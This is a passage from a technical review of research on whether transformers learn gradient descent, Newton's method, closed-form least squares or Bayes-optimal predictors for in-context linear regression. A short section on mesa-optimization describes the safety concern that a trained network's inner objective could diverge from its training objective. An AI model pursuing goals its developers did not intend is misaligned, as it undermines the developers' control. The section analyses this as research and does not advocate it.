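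Comparing a network with a reference algorithm whose numbers have been fitted is still a test if the match can fail. Researchers can fit the numbers on ordinary prompts and then check the match on unusual ones, as von Oswald and colleagues did with rescaled inputs. They can also fit a rival algorithm with as many adjustable numbers and see which matches the network better. Von Oswald and colleagues compared their networks only with GD and GD++, so they did not run this second check.

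### Why training should lead to gradient descent

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proved that the best possible weights for a single linear layer carry out a step of gradient descent.

For Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all d directions, the best step size is easy to find. On average over prompts with n examples, a step of size β leaves this fraction of the squared error:

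1 − 2βn + β²n(n + d + 1).

The fraction of the error left is smallest at β = 1/(n + d + 1), where it equals (d + 1)/(n + d + 1). With few examples, S varies a lot from prompt to prompt, so the best step is shorter. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the best single linear layer leaves 21/61, or about a third, of the error. The 12-layer network that Garg and colleagues trained had an error of 0.0006 on the same scale, so a theorem about one linear layer is little evidence of how that network works.

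If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer takes a preconditioned step. In a direction where the inputs have variance λᵢ, it multiplies the step by

1 / [(n + 1)λᵢ/n + (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/n].

With many examples this approaches 1/λᵢ, so the matrix approaches the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, which records their variances and correlations. With few examples, the second term shortens the step, much as the penalty does in ridge regression. According to Ahn and colleagues, Mahankali and colleagues (2023) also worked out the best single linear layer, for a different data distribution.

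The best weights explain little about a trained network if training gets stuck before reaching them. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved that, for one linear layer, gradient flow reaches the best weights from suitable random starting points. Gradient flow is an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that the resulting solver is limited because its preconditioning matrix is part of the network's weights, so it reflects the training inputs and cannot adjust to a new prompt. If the test inputs are twice as large, their covariance is four times as large, and on long prompts the layer behaves as if the hidden weights were four times their true size. Training on prompts with many different input distributions did not fix this in a single linear layer. Larger transformers with softmax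 handled such changes better in their experiments, which suggests that these models do something a fixed preconditioned step can't.

The theory is less complete for deeper linear networks. Ahn and colleagues proved that weights corresponding to GD++ form a critical point, where the gradient of the error is zero. They also showed that there can be several critical points, and a critical point need not be the best solution. But when they trained three-layer networks of a restricted form, the weights approached the predicted values and the error approached zero.

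Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, got further by making every layer share the same weights. They also fixed most of the weights in advance, in a pattern that leaves the inputs unchanged from layer to layer and so excludes GD++. They proved that the best network in this family runs preconditioned gradient descent, with a preconditioning matrix close to the inverse covariance of the inputs. They also proved that training by gradient flow gets close to this solution when the inputs vary equally in all directions.

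The result follows largely from the restrictions on the network. Every network in the family that doesn't use one remaining vector of weights takes preconditioned gradient descent steps, so the theorem mainly shows which preconditioning matrix is best. It also requires very long prompts, with more than 600 million examples for two loops in 10 dimensions, although the experiments gave similar results with very few.

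One of those experiments is a better test of the algorithm. Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks with two or five loops, then ran them with many more. The error kept falling, both on prompts like those in training and on inputs with a different covariance. The test involved no fitted numbers, and the extra loops would have ruined a computation that worked only with the number of loops used in training.

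### Starting points, softmax and faster steps

More recent work has found that small changes to the task or the network change which procedure is best. The best procedure is often still a variant of gradient descent, but not the plain version.

One such change is to the starting point. The experiments above drew hidden weights with an average of zero, so w = 0 was a sensible place to start. If the hidden weights instead cluster around some vector m, a good GD step should start from m, and its prediction from m·x. A standard linear layer has a zero in the query's label slot and can only add sums over the examples to it, so it can't simply add m·x. In *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that such a layer does worse than one GD step from m, by an amount that grows with the squared length of m. Adding attention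 heads helped only until there was one more head than dimensions, and did not close the gap. When they let the network learn a first guess for the query's label, a single head matched the GD step again.

With softmax and small scores, the attention weight on example i is roughly

(1/n)[1 + c(xᵢ − x̄)·x],

where x̄ is the average of the example inputs and c is a small number. The 1 in the brackets contributes the plain average of the labels, which a GD step does not contain. A second head can cancel it, if both its scores and its output have the opposite sign. The sum of the two heads is then proportional to Σ yᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)·x, a GD step with the inputs measured from their average.

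This explains why a second head helped so much in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that training a single softmax layer from random weights reliably produces such opposing heads, and it calls the result debiased gradient descent. A layer with only one head learned a kernel smoother instead. The two descriptions are not equivalent here, and which one fits depends on the number of heads. The softmax layer also handled prompts longer than those in training, which a linear layer can do only if its sums are rescaled for the new length.

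Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), works out the best matrix for two layers to share when inputs are two-dimensional and vary equally in all directions. With fewer than 15 examples, the matrix only rescales the gradient. With 15 or more, it also has a skew-symmetric part (one that equals minus its own transpose), which turns each step slightly away from the gradient.

A rotation can help because the same matrix acts twice. Rotating a vector twice by 90 degrees reverses its direction, which scaling it twice by the same number never does. A small rotation can therefore cancel some of the error that two identical scaling steps would leave. This is still preconditioned gradient descent, since the matrix is the same for every prompt, but few people looking for a standard algorithm would have guessed it. Ott also found that the formula Ahn and colleagues gave for these steps lacks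 a transpose. The omission makes no difference for symmetric matrices, but it reverses the rotation when the matrix has a skew-symmetric part.

Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, changed what the network has to produce. Instead of predicting a label in one pass, their linear attention layer writes out a series of estimates of the hidden weights, each of which it can use for the next. This is a simple model of chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In a first stage they trained the layer to copy the steps of GD, and it learned to do so. In a second stage they trained it to bring every estimate close to the true weights, with no algorithm to copy. It then learned the heavy-ball method, which adds to each GD step a fraction μ of the previous change:

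w′ = w − α(Sw − Xᵀy) + μ(w − w_previous).

The estimate keeps some of its speed, like a rolling ball, and usually converges faster than under plain GD. The step sizes α and the fractions μ can differ from step to step. The layer's estimates approach those of the heavy-ball method with the best values of α and μ. Cai and Cao proved this for large problems in which the number of steps grows extremely slowly with the dimension and the weights start in a special form. They chose prompts whose length is proportional to the dimension, because with much longer prompts S is so even that plain GD converges as fast as the heavy-ball method.

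In these results, training favors the algorithm that lowers the error most among those the architecture can implement. For one linear layer and zero-mean weights, that algorithm is a step of gradient descent. A 12-layer network with softmax can implement many more algorithms, so evidence that a small linear network runs gradient descent is only weak evidence that the larger one does.

### Mesa-optimization

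Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimizers, a term from Hubinger and colleagues (2019) for a trained network that itself carries out optimization. The outer optimization is training, which adjusts the network's weights over many tasks to lower the error on the query. The inner optimization takes place within a single prompt, where each layer lowers the squared error on that prompt's examples.

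For one linear layer, the trained weights match a construction in which the update is exactly a gradient descent step on the squared error. Training produced this step even though nobody programmed it into the network and the objective rewarded only accurate predictions.

However, this optimization is very limited. The layer never computes the squared error, compares alternatives or checks whether a step has helped. On inputs much larger than those in training, it applies the same update even though this raises the error on the examples. A more capable optimizer would detect the increase and shorten its step.

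Researchers in AI safety worry about mesa-optimizers mainly because the inner objective might differ from the outer one, so that a network could pursue something its developers did not intend. Regression without noise is a poor setting for studying this because, when the examples determine the hidden weights, the same weight vector minimizes the error on both the examples and the query. With noisy labels, different weights minimize the two errors. OLS has the lowest error on the examples, but ridge regression predicts new labels better. Von Oswald and colleagues used noiseless labels and left noisy data to later work, so their experiments do not show which error a trained network would minimize when it can't minimize both.

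## The case for faster solvers: Newton's method and closed-form least squares

If each layer of a transformer took one plain gradient descent step, its predictions would improve slowly from layer to layer. Fu and colleagues measured the rate of improvement in a trained network and found that gradient descent would need hundreds of steps to match the later layers. They concluded that the network runs something much closer to Newton's method. Other researchers have shown that a transformer could also compute least squares from an explicit formula.

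### Comparing layers with iterations

Fu and colleagues used the same task and 12-layer architecture as Garg and colleagues. The network produces a prediction only after its last layer, so to get one from every layer, they froze the network and trained a new linear readout for each layer that turns the vector at the query's position into a predicted label. They then compared each layer with each iteration of a known algorithm, using two measures.

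The first measure is the similarity of errors. For one prompt, they listed a method's prediction errors after one example, two examples and so on up to 40, and took the cosine similarity of two such lists. It equals 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The second measure is the similarity of induced weights. They held the examples fixed, fitted a weight vector to a method's predictions for many queries, and took the cosine similarity of two such vectors. For each layer, the table gives the iteration that matched it best by similarity of errors.

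| Layer | Closest Newton iteration | Similarity | Closest number of GD steps | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 | 0.870 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.927 | 50 | 0.905 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.980 | about 200 | 0.974 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.993 | about 900 | 0.986 |
| 12 | 21 | 0.994 | about 1,250 | 0.987 |

From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer adds about three Newton iterations, while the matching number of GD steps roughly doubles with each layer from layer 5 on. The GD matches for early layers are rough because the comparison included only step counts of 1 and multiples of 50. Little changes after layer 9 because the network has nearly reached the OLS solution. Results were similar with one attention head per layer and with slightly noisy labels.

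The similarity scores provide little support for Newton's method over gradient descent. Measured by induced weights, gradient descent matches the last layer slightly better, at 0.978 against 0.974. Both methods pass through similar estimates on their way to the ordinary least squares solution, so most layers closely match some step of each. The evidence for Newton's method comes from how many steps each method needs to match a layer.

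High scores are also easy to get on the first measure, error similarity. The first two layers score 0.92 against the first Newton iteration, although their induced weights are unrelated to that iteration's weights. Two predictors that have made little progress both make errors close to the full size of the label, so their errors look alike. Any two methods close to OLS make nearly the same errors on short prompts, where the examples don't determine the answer, and almost no errors on long ones.

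As a control, the researchers trained a 10-layer LSTM, an older architecture that reads a sequence one item at a time, on the same task. A readout from its first layer predicted as well as the whole network. Retrained readouts therefore do not produce steady improvement over the layers in every network.

### Why uneven inputs slow gradient descent

The two methods differ most when S has a large condition number κ. The error surface is then steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. GD needs a step small enough to keep the error from growing in the steepest direction, and a step that small barely changes the weights in the flattest direction.

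With κ = 100, GD needs about 230 steps at the best fixed step size to reduce the error in the flattest direction to 1% of its initial value. Newton's method needs eight iterations from a matching start, which successively leave 0.96, 0.92, 0.85, 0.73, 0.53, 0.28, 0.08 and 0.006 of the initial error in that direction. With κ = 10,000, GD needs about 23,000 steps and Newton's method needs 15 iterations.

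Fu and colleagues repeated their experiment with inputs whose variance was 100 in ten directions and 1 in the other ten. The last layers still matched Newton's method after about 21 iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge.

They also chose the directions at random for each prompt, so no direction has more variance than another when averaged over prompts. A preconditioning matrix stored in the network's weights therefore can't correct for the unevenness within each prompt. If each layer takes one step, the result also counts against preconditioned GD with one fixed matrix, the algorithm that Ahn and colleagues and Gatmiry and colleagues derived for linear networks.

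### The starting point of Newton's method

The paper gives a starting point for Newton's method that doesn't work as printed. It starts from M = αS with α = 2/‖SSᵀ‖, where ‖SSᵀ‖ is the square of the largest eigenvalue of S. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, the fraction of the error left after k iterations is

(1 − αs²) raised to the power 2ᵏ.

It shrinks to zero only if αs² lies strictly between 0 and 2. With the printed constant, αs² is exactly 2 in the direction of the largest eigenvalue. The expression in brackets is then −1, and the first iteration squares it to 1, where it stays. In exact arithmetic, the method never fits that part of the weights. Any smaller positive constant, such as 1/‖SSᵀ‖, avoids the problem.

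The mistake probably doesn't affect the experiments. A method that missed one direction out of 20 would have an error similarity to OLS of about 0.91, but the reported similarity to the last layer, which nearly computes OLS, is 0.994. The experiments presumably used a smaller constant.

The choice of starting point changes what "three iterations per layer" means. In a flat direction, Newton's method started from αS needs 2ᵏ to reach about 1/(αs²), whereas GD needs about 1/(βs) steps. Halving s doubles the number of GD steps but quadruples 2ᵏ, which takes two more Newton iterations. Two Newton iterations therefore correspond to roughly one doubling of the GD steps. Iteration 14 then corresponds to about 2⁷ = 128 GD steps and iteration 20 to about 1,024, reasonably close to the 200 and 900 in the table. Three iterations per layer multiply the equivalent number of GD steps by a little under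 three. That number still grows exponentially with depth, but many procedures could produce such growth.

### From a convergence rate to an algorithm

The measured rate is strong evidence against plain gradient descent with any fixed number of steps per layer, including one, but much weaker evidence for Newton's method.

One problem is that the network never uses the readouts that the researchers retrained for its middle layers. An accurate readout at layer 5 shows that a good prediction is available there as a linear function of the activations, not that layer 6 takes this prediction and improves it. A readout can also reduce the error itself. Suppose a layer stored the estimates from 12 successive GD steps on a problem with κ = 100. The last estimate alone leaves 79% of the error in the flattest direction, but a suitable fixed combination of all 12 leaves at most 18% in any direction. Even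 this large improvement isn't nearly enough to make plain GD fit the measurements.

A layer also need not correspond to one step of an algorithm. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run Newton's method with one iteration per layer. In their construction, each example's position stores its input x and the product Mx. Attention computes MSMx from these products, and the feed-forward network completes the update to (2M − MSM)x. Three further layers set up the starting point and five turn the result into a prediction, so a 12-layer network built this way can run only four iterations. The trained network matched 21 iterations, so it can't be using this construction. The update layers also attend to all the examples and replace softmax with another function, whereas the trained network used softmax and could attend only to earlier positions.

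The number of layers per iteration in such proofs depends on how efficient the construction is. Fu and colleagues mention an earlier construction by Giannou and colleagues (2023) that needed 13 layers for each Newton iteration.

Fu and colleagues also found a similarly steady match with BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the inverse matrix from successive gradients. They therefore say only that the network approximates some second-order method, one that uses the curvature of the error surface as well as its slope. After about 40 steps, the conjugate gradient method, which chooses each new direction to avoid undoing earlier progress, matched the last layer as closely as Newton's method did. But the number of its steps that matched best was about 4 at layer 5, 7 at layer 6, at least 12 at layer 7 and at least 24 at layer 8, so a fixed number of conjugate gradient steps per layer would not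 explain the network either.

GD++, a variant of gradient descent in which each layer also transforms the inputs, can reach the faster rate too. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that if the eigenvalues of S lie in a known range, the number of layers GD++ needs grows at the same rate as the number of Newton iterations.

Their proof uses every layer except the last to transform the inputs so that the eigenvalues of S are closer together. Each of these layers replaces an eigenvalue s with s(1 − γs)². With γ set to 1/(3λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue, each layer divides a large condition number by about 9/4 and reduces a condition number of 1 + δ to about 1 + ¾δ² for small δ. Starting from a condition number of 100, successive layers give about 45, 20, 9.3, 4.4, 2.3, 1.4, 1.07 and 1.003. One GD step on the transformed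 inputs then removes more than 99.8% of the error in every direction, whereas nine plain GD steps would leave over 80% of the error in the flattest direction.

Cutting the condition number by 9/4 per layer has about the same effect as multiplying the number of GD steps by 9/4. Fu and colleagues' trained network progressed at about this pace, so their measurements can't distinguish Newton's method from GD++. The measurements are evidence against the exact network in the proof, which computes nothing from the labels until its last layer, so retraining a readout on an earlier layer would not produce useful predictions. But a GD++ network can also take a GD step in every layer, as did the trained ones that von Oswald and colleagues studied.

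Training finds fast versions of GD++. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained separate GD++ networks with one to seven layers on noiseless prompts with 20 examples in 10 dimensions. The loss was 0.019 with three layers, about 10⁻⁴ with four, 10⁻⁷ with five and 3 × 10⁻¹² with seven.

Fu and colleagues also cite theorems showing that gradient-based methods can't converge much faster than GD. These theorems apply to methods that use the examples only through gradients. An attention layer can access the examples directly, and GD++ avoids the limit by transforming them.

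Fu and colleagues count the GD++ result as support for their claim because GD++ implicitly approximates the matrix inverse. Von Oswald and colleagues had presented the same algorithm as a form of gradient descent. Much of this disagreement is about what to call GD++. The substantive finding is that the network corrects for the curvature of each prompt's error surface, which neither plain gradient descent nor a fixed preconditioning matrix does.

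### Constructions that solve the problem directly

A transformer might also compute the matrix inverse by a formula, without successive approximation. Akyürek and colleagues showed how to do one step of this for ridge regression. Each new example x adds the matrix xxᵀ to S, and the Sherman–Morrison formula updates the inverse accordingly. If B is the inverse of the old matrix A, then

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = B − Bxxᵀ B / (1 + xᵀBx).

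In one dimension, for example, adding x = 1 to A = 4 gives an inverse of 0.25 − 0.0625/1.25 = 0.2, which equals 1/(4 + 1). The update is exact, so after processing every example it gives the ridge answer.

Akyürek and colleagues proved that a fixed number of layers can perform one such update and that stacking more layers gives more updates. They note that their proofs bound the size a network needs to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. This construction is unlikely to describe their trained networks, because 40 examples would need 40 successive updates and the network in their main experiments had only 16 layers.

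To hold the inverse matrix, the construction also needs vectors whose length grows with the square of the dimension. In 20 dimensions a symmetric matrix has 210 distinct entries, but Fu and colleagues found that transformers with vectors of 32 numbers could closely match OLS. It is not obvious how a vector that short could hold the whole inverse at one position.

*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that transformers can approximate the answers given by least squares, ridge regression and several other methods. The networks in its proofs reach those answers by gradient descent, with L + 1 layers for L steps. A theorem that transformers can "implement ridge regression" therefore need not involve a formula for the matrix inverse.

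They also showed how a transformer could choose between algorithms. The best ridge penalty depends on the noise, which may differ from prompt to prompt. In one construction, the network fits ridge regression with several penalties to some of the examples, tests each fit on the rest, and uses the one that predicts best. In another, it first computes a summary of the prompt, which can show whether the task is regression or classification.

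One trained transformer came close to the Bayes predictor at two noise levels, 0.1 and 0.5. With 20 examples, it did better than ridge regression with any single penalty. This shows that the network adapts to the noise, but not that it compares several fits.

Vladymyrov and colleagues found another way for networks to adapt to noise. They trained linear attention networks on prompts whose noise level varied between 0 and 5. With seven layers, the loss was 0.047 higher than that of ridge regression with the true noise level. The gap was 0.049 for ridge regression with a carefully tuned noise estimate and 0.344 for GD++. These networks have no separate fits to choose from. The paper's analysis shows that one layer can mix the labels into the inputs so that the next GD step is shorter when the examples fit a line badly. Another kind of layer shrinks the labels by an amount that depends on their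 size. So we can't tell from a network's ability to handle several noise levels whether it selects among solutions or adjusts a single one.

### Whether training finds the closed-form route

Two papers from 2026 go further and check trained networks for the route they construct. In July, Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, considered a line with a slope and an intercept. With a single input variable, least squares needs only an ordinary division. The prediction for a query u is

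ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the example inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the labels.

His network has two layers of linear attention, with four numbers at each position. The first layer subtracts the averages. The second uses attention to form a vector (V, c, −c, −V), where c is a tiny multiple of C(u − x̄). Layer normalization then divides this vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which is almost V/√2 because c is so small. For example, (4, 0.01, −0.01, −4) has a standard deviation of about 2.83, so 0.01 becomes about 0.0035, which is √2 times 0.01/4. The readout scales the result back up.

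The July version includes the query in its averages, which causes a small error unless the prompt is long. In November, Hagiwara removed this error by masking the query, so the averages cover only the examples.

For each version, he trained ten networks on prompts with 50 examples, giving each network different random starting weights and data. If a network divides by V as the construction does, then 1/V should rise and fall with the factor by which layer normalization multiplies the vector at the query's position in the second layer. He measured the correlation between the two over 1,000 prompts.

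| Version | Runs with a correlation above 0.9 | Range over all ten runs | Correlation in the most accurate run |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 2 of 10 | −0.01 to 0.93 | 0.51 |
| November | 2 of 10 | 0.22 to 0.99 | 0.97 |

In July the most accurate network didn't show the expected division, which Hagiwara took as a sign that another solver exists. In November the most accurate network did show it, but four of the others were more accurate than the network with the highest correlation, 0.99.

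Hagiwara examined the best November network more closely. Its output was almost exactly ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄), with coefficients within 0.3% of the right values, which confirms that it computes least squares. The parts that make up the output are more informative about the procedure, and they differ from his construction. The construction puts the whole answer at the query's position, but in the trained network that position supplied the slope and the other positions supplied most of the constant term. Both parts also contained extra terms that canceled in the sum, such as 0.72 times ȳ/V in one and −0.72 times ȳ/V in the other. Hagiwara attributes these differences to different weights being able to represent the same computation. Alternatively, the network may share the division step with his construction but little else.

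A low correlation doesn't prove that a network avoids division either, because it might divide at another position or in the first layer. The result therefore shows only that two of the ten networks passed one particular check.

The training also favored a compact formula, because the target was the least-squares prediction rather than the query's true label, and a penalty pushed unneeded weights toward zero. Two layers leave little room for repeated gradient descent steps, and Hagiwara suggests that a larger network might use that method. With 20 input variables, least squares needs a matrix inverse, which a single division can't provide.

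The ten runs of each version used the same architecture and the same kind of task, but their correlations differed widely. Some of these networks may well compute least squares in different ways, so finding the algorithm in one trained network may not show which algorithm another runs.

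## The case for describing the network by the prediction it approximates

Training pushes networks on the same task toward the same answers, though they may compute those answers differently. One can therefore describe a network by the predictor it approximates, without specifying its algorithm. On this view, a network trained on regression prompts behaves like the Bayes predictor because no other predictor has a lower training loss.

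To see why, fix the examples in a prompt and the query, and let m be the Bayes prediction, which is the label's average value given the examples. If the network predicts p, its expected squared error is

(variance of the label) + (p − m)².

The network cannot change the variance, so the loss is lowest when p = m. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes the equivalent result for networks that output a probability for every possible next token, and notes that it holds exactly only with unlimited data, a sufficiently expressive network and perfect optimization. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how closely a real network approaches the Bayes predictor.

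### Comparing predictions and implied weights

Akyürek and colleagues compared a trained transformer with standard solvers using two measures. The prediction difference is the average squared gap between two methods' predictions. The weight difference is the average squared distance between their induced weights, which are the weight vectors fitted to each method's predictions for many queries.

The two measures overlap a great deal. Suppose that the queries are standard Gaussian, and that the network's prediction is ŵ·x + r(x), where ŵ is the fitted weight vector and r(x) is whatever a linear function can't capture. For a solver that predicts v·x, the prediction difference on one set of examples is

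‖ŵ − v‖² + average of r(x)².

If a network is linear in the query, r is zero and the two measures are equal, so agreement on both is only one piece of evidence. Using both is useful mainly because a difference between them shows that the network is nonlinear in the query.

The main network had 16 layers and worked on noiseless prompts in 8 dimensions. Both measures of its difference from OLS, divided by the dimension, stayed below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The network agreed much less well with a single step of gradient descent (GD), one pass of GD through the examples one at a time, ridge regression with a fixed penalty, or an average over the three nearest examples. With fewer than 8 examples, its predictions followed the minimum-norm solution. The Bayesian account explains this because the hidden weights come from a Gaussian centered at zero, so the best guess is zero in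 any direction the examples don't cover. However, GD from w = 0 also ends at the minimum-norm solution, for a different reason.

Noisy labels provide a better test because theory gives the ridge penalty in advance, so the match could easily have failed. The Bayes predictor is ridge regression with penalty σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² is the variance of the hidden weights. Akyürek and colleagues varied both and checked which penalty gave predictions closest to the network's on prompts with too few examples to determine the weights. The closest penalty was σ²/τ² in every setting.

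Smaller networks behaved differently. On noiseless prompts, a one-layer network was closest to a single GD step, though still a poor match. Networks with 2 to 4 layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with 8 or more matched OLS. Narrowing the network had a similar effect to making it shallower. Without noise, the Bayes predictor is OLS regardless of network size, so the small networks did not approximate it. A network's behavior can therefore be predicted from its training objective only if the network is large enough to approximate the predictor that objective favors.

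### Why the closest match may not be the algorithm

The closest solver depends on which solvers are compared. Akyürek and colleagues included a single GD step but not several steps on all the examples, and several steps can look a lot like ridge regression. Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue s, ridge regression recovers the fraction s/(s + λ) of the OLS weight, and t steps of GD recover 1 − (1 − βs)ᵗ. The table compares these fractions for many small steps with βt = 1/λ.

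| Eigenvalue s | Ridge regression | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1λ | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| λ | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10λ | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Ridge regression and gradient descent stopped after a few steps both fit mainly the directions in which the inputs vary most. A network that runs a few steps of gradient descent could therefore come out closest to ridge regression because the list of candidates lacks a better match. To show that a network implements ridge regression, one would have to rule out such alternatives and then identify the procedure it uses to compute the ridge solution.

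Two Bayesian accounts can also make the same prediction but differ in other ways. Aswadi and colleagues describe a case with two weights and a single example, x = (1, 1) with label 1. One account starts from a Gaussian prior (the distribution of the weights before any examples), and the other from a spike-and-slab prior, under which each weight has a good chance of being almost zero. After the example, the average weight vector is (0.5, 0.5) under both, so both predict 0 for the query (1, −1). But under the Gaussian prior the label is most likely to be near 0, while under the spike-and-slab prior it is most likely to be clearly above or below 0.

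To tell such accounts apart, Aswadi and colleagues use predictive Monte Carlo, which requires a network that outputs probabilities for the next label. They sample a label from these probabilities, add it to the prompt, supply another input and continue for many more examples, then fit a weight vector to the whole sequence. Repeating this many times gives a set of weight vectors that approximates the distribution over hidden weights implied by the network's predictions. This reveals much more than average predictions do, but it uses only outputs and does not show how the network computes them.

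### Remembering tasks or solving new ones

In the experiments so far, every prompt had new hidden weights. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew a fixed set of T weight vectors from a standard Gaussian and used only these in training. The inputs and the noise were still new each time. The Bayes predictor for this training distribution is no longer ridge regression. It knows the training tasks v₁, …, v_T and averages them:

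ŵ = Σ pᵢvᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − Xvᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

The weights pᵢ add up to 1, and the tasks that fit the examples best get the most weight. For new tasks from the full Gaussian, the best predictor is ridge regression with λ = σ².

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, σ² is 0.25 and the only training tasks are the slopes 1 and 3. A prompt gives two examples from a new task with slope 2.2, (1, 2.2) and (2, 4.4). The squared errors add up to 7.2 for slope 1 and 3.2 for slope 3, which makes slope 3 about 3,000 times more probable. The memorizing predictor therefore uses a slope of almost exactly 3, while ridge regression gives 2.10.

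Raventós and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer on regression tasks with 8 dimensions, up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25. With up to about 2⁶ = 64 training tasks, the network's error on those tasks was close to the memorizing predictor's, but on new tasks the network did much worse than ridge regression. With more training tasks, it became more like ridge regression. They also tested new tasks between pairs of training tasks. With 2⁵ training tasks, the network did as poorly at the midpoint as the memorizing predictor. With 2¹⁰ it did better than the memorizing predictor but worse than ridge regression, and with 2¹⁵ it did as well as ridge regression.

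Training on two or four times as many prompts moved the network away from ridge regression with 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, but closer to it with 2¹⁵ or more. The second result was less expected, because the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss, so further training should bring the network closer to that predictor. Even the shortest training run showed each of 2¹⁵ tasks in about 3,900 prompts, so the network had many chances to learn them.

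Raventós and colleagues replaced each stored task in the memorizing predictor with a Gaussian distribution of the best possible width. The network still did better than this modified predictor on new tasks, so it was not just storing the training tasks imprecisely. They concluded that Bayesian inference on the training distribution can't fully explain in-context learning.

They call the result "non-Bayesian", although ridge regression is itself the Bayes predictor for the Gaussian that the tasks were drawn from. With many tasks, the network learned a predictor whose training loss was above the minimum, which refutes the simple argument that a network's behavior follows from the minimum of its training loss. Explaining why it learned ridge regression in particular requires some knowledge of how networks learn.

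### Why ridge regression comes first

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers an explanation based on kernel regression, a much simpler kind of model. Kernel regression compares a new prompt with every training prompt using a fixed similarity formula, then predicts a weighted sum of their labels. It has no layers and learns no internal features. On a small version of the task, with 5 dimensions, 7 examples per prompt and 16 training tasks, its error on new tasks still fell close to that of ridge regression. The paper's theory matches the experiments up to 50,000 training prompts and predicts that with far more prompts, the model will memorize.

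The memorizing predictor can be split into polynomials in the numbers in the prompt, and kernel regression learns the low-degree ones first. By the time it has learned the degree-three parts, it approximates ridge regression. (The prediction after one gradient descent step, β Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), also has degree three, since each term multiplies a label, an input and the query.) The higher-degree parts depend on finer statistics of the particular training tasks, and learning them turns the model into a memorizer. Turnbull and Simon therefore describe generalizing as underfitting the memorizing solution.

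They also found signs of this in transformers. When they removed higher-order statistics from the training tasks without changing the number of tasks, memorization came much later. In their view, memorization depends on how closely the training tasks resemble a Gaussian sample, not on how many there are.

This result supports describing networks by their predictors, because the same description covers two very different kinds of model. It also shows that we can learn little about mechanism from the description, since a kernel model can't be improving an estimate from layer to layer but still passes through a stage that resembles ridge regression.

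### A weighted mix of two predictors

Between the extremes, a network matches neither predictor exactly. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, model its output as a mix:

prediction = q × (memorizing prediction) + (1 − q) × (generalizing prediction).

In regression, the generalizing predictor is ridge regression. The weight q depends on the number of training steps N and on the number of tasks:

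log[q/(1 − q)] = c·N¹⁻ᵃ·(L_gen − L_mem) − (K_memᵇ − K_genᵇ)·log 2.

L_gen and L_mem are the two predictors' average losses on the training tasks. K_gen and K_mem measure the predictors' complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing each predictor's code together with any tasks it must store. They fit a, b and c to the network's outputs.

Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and favors ridge regression, which stores no tasks. The memorizing predictor has the lower loss, and this advantage counts for more as training continues. With a moderate number of tasks, the network therefore generalizes first and memorizes later. With more tasks, the memorizing predictor becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, so the switch to memorizing happens later or not at all in any practical training run.

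Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers to 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, across 11 training runs, and held back the rest for testing. They repeated this for networks of different widths and prompts of different lengths and dimensions. In regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. That figure is easier to reach than it seems, because on long prompts from training tasks both predictors, and any mix of them, are close to the true labels. A better test is the correlation between q and how far the network has moved from one predictor toward the other, which was 0.99.

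The fits cover only prompts from the training tasks, and they leave out the start of training, when the network resembles neither predictor. In three settings of a separate classification task, the researchers also had to adjust the complexity measure by multiplying the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five. And a network whose outputs look like a mix of the two predictors' outputs doesn't necessarily compute both predictions and average them.

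Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that, above a threshold number of tasks, more training only brings the network closer to ridge regression. In their networks with 256 and 512 tasks, the distance to ridge regression kept falling, but the distance to the memorizing predictor fell faster. They expect that such networks would eventually move away from ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues had trained a smaller network for 2 million steps and did not see this happen above its threshold. The measurements don't conflict, because both groups saw networks approach ridge regression, and a finite training run can't show what would happen with more training.

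The two groups also disagree about the word "Bayesian". Wurgaft and colleagues argue that one should ask under which assumptions a network is Bayesian, and they count a preference for simple predictors as one such assumption. Almost any behavior could be called Bayesian if one were free enough to choose the assumptions. Their account avoids this problem because its formula, which has three fitted numbers, must also predict the conditions they left out when fitting it.

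### Separate mechanisms behind the phases

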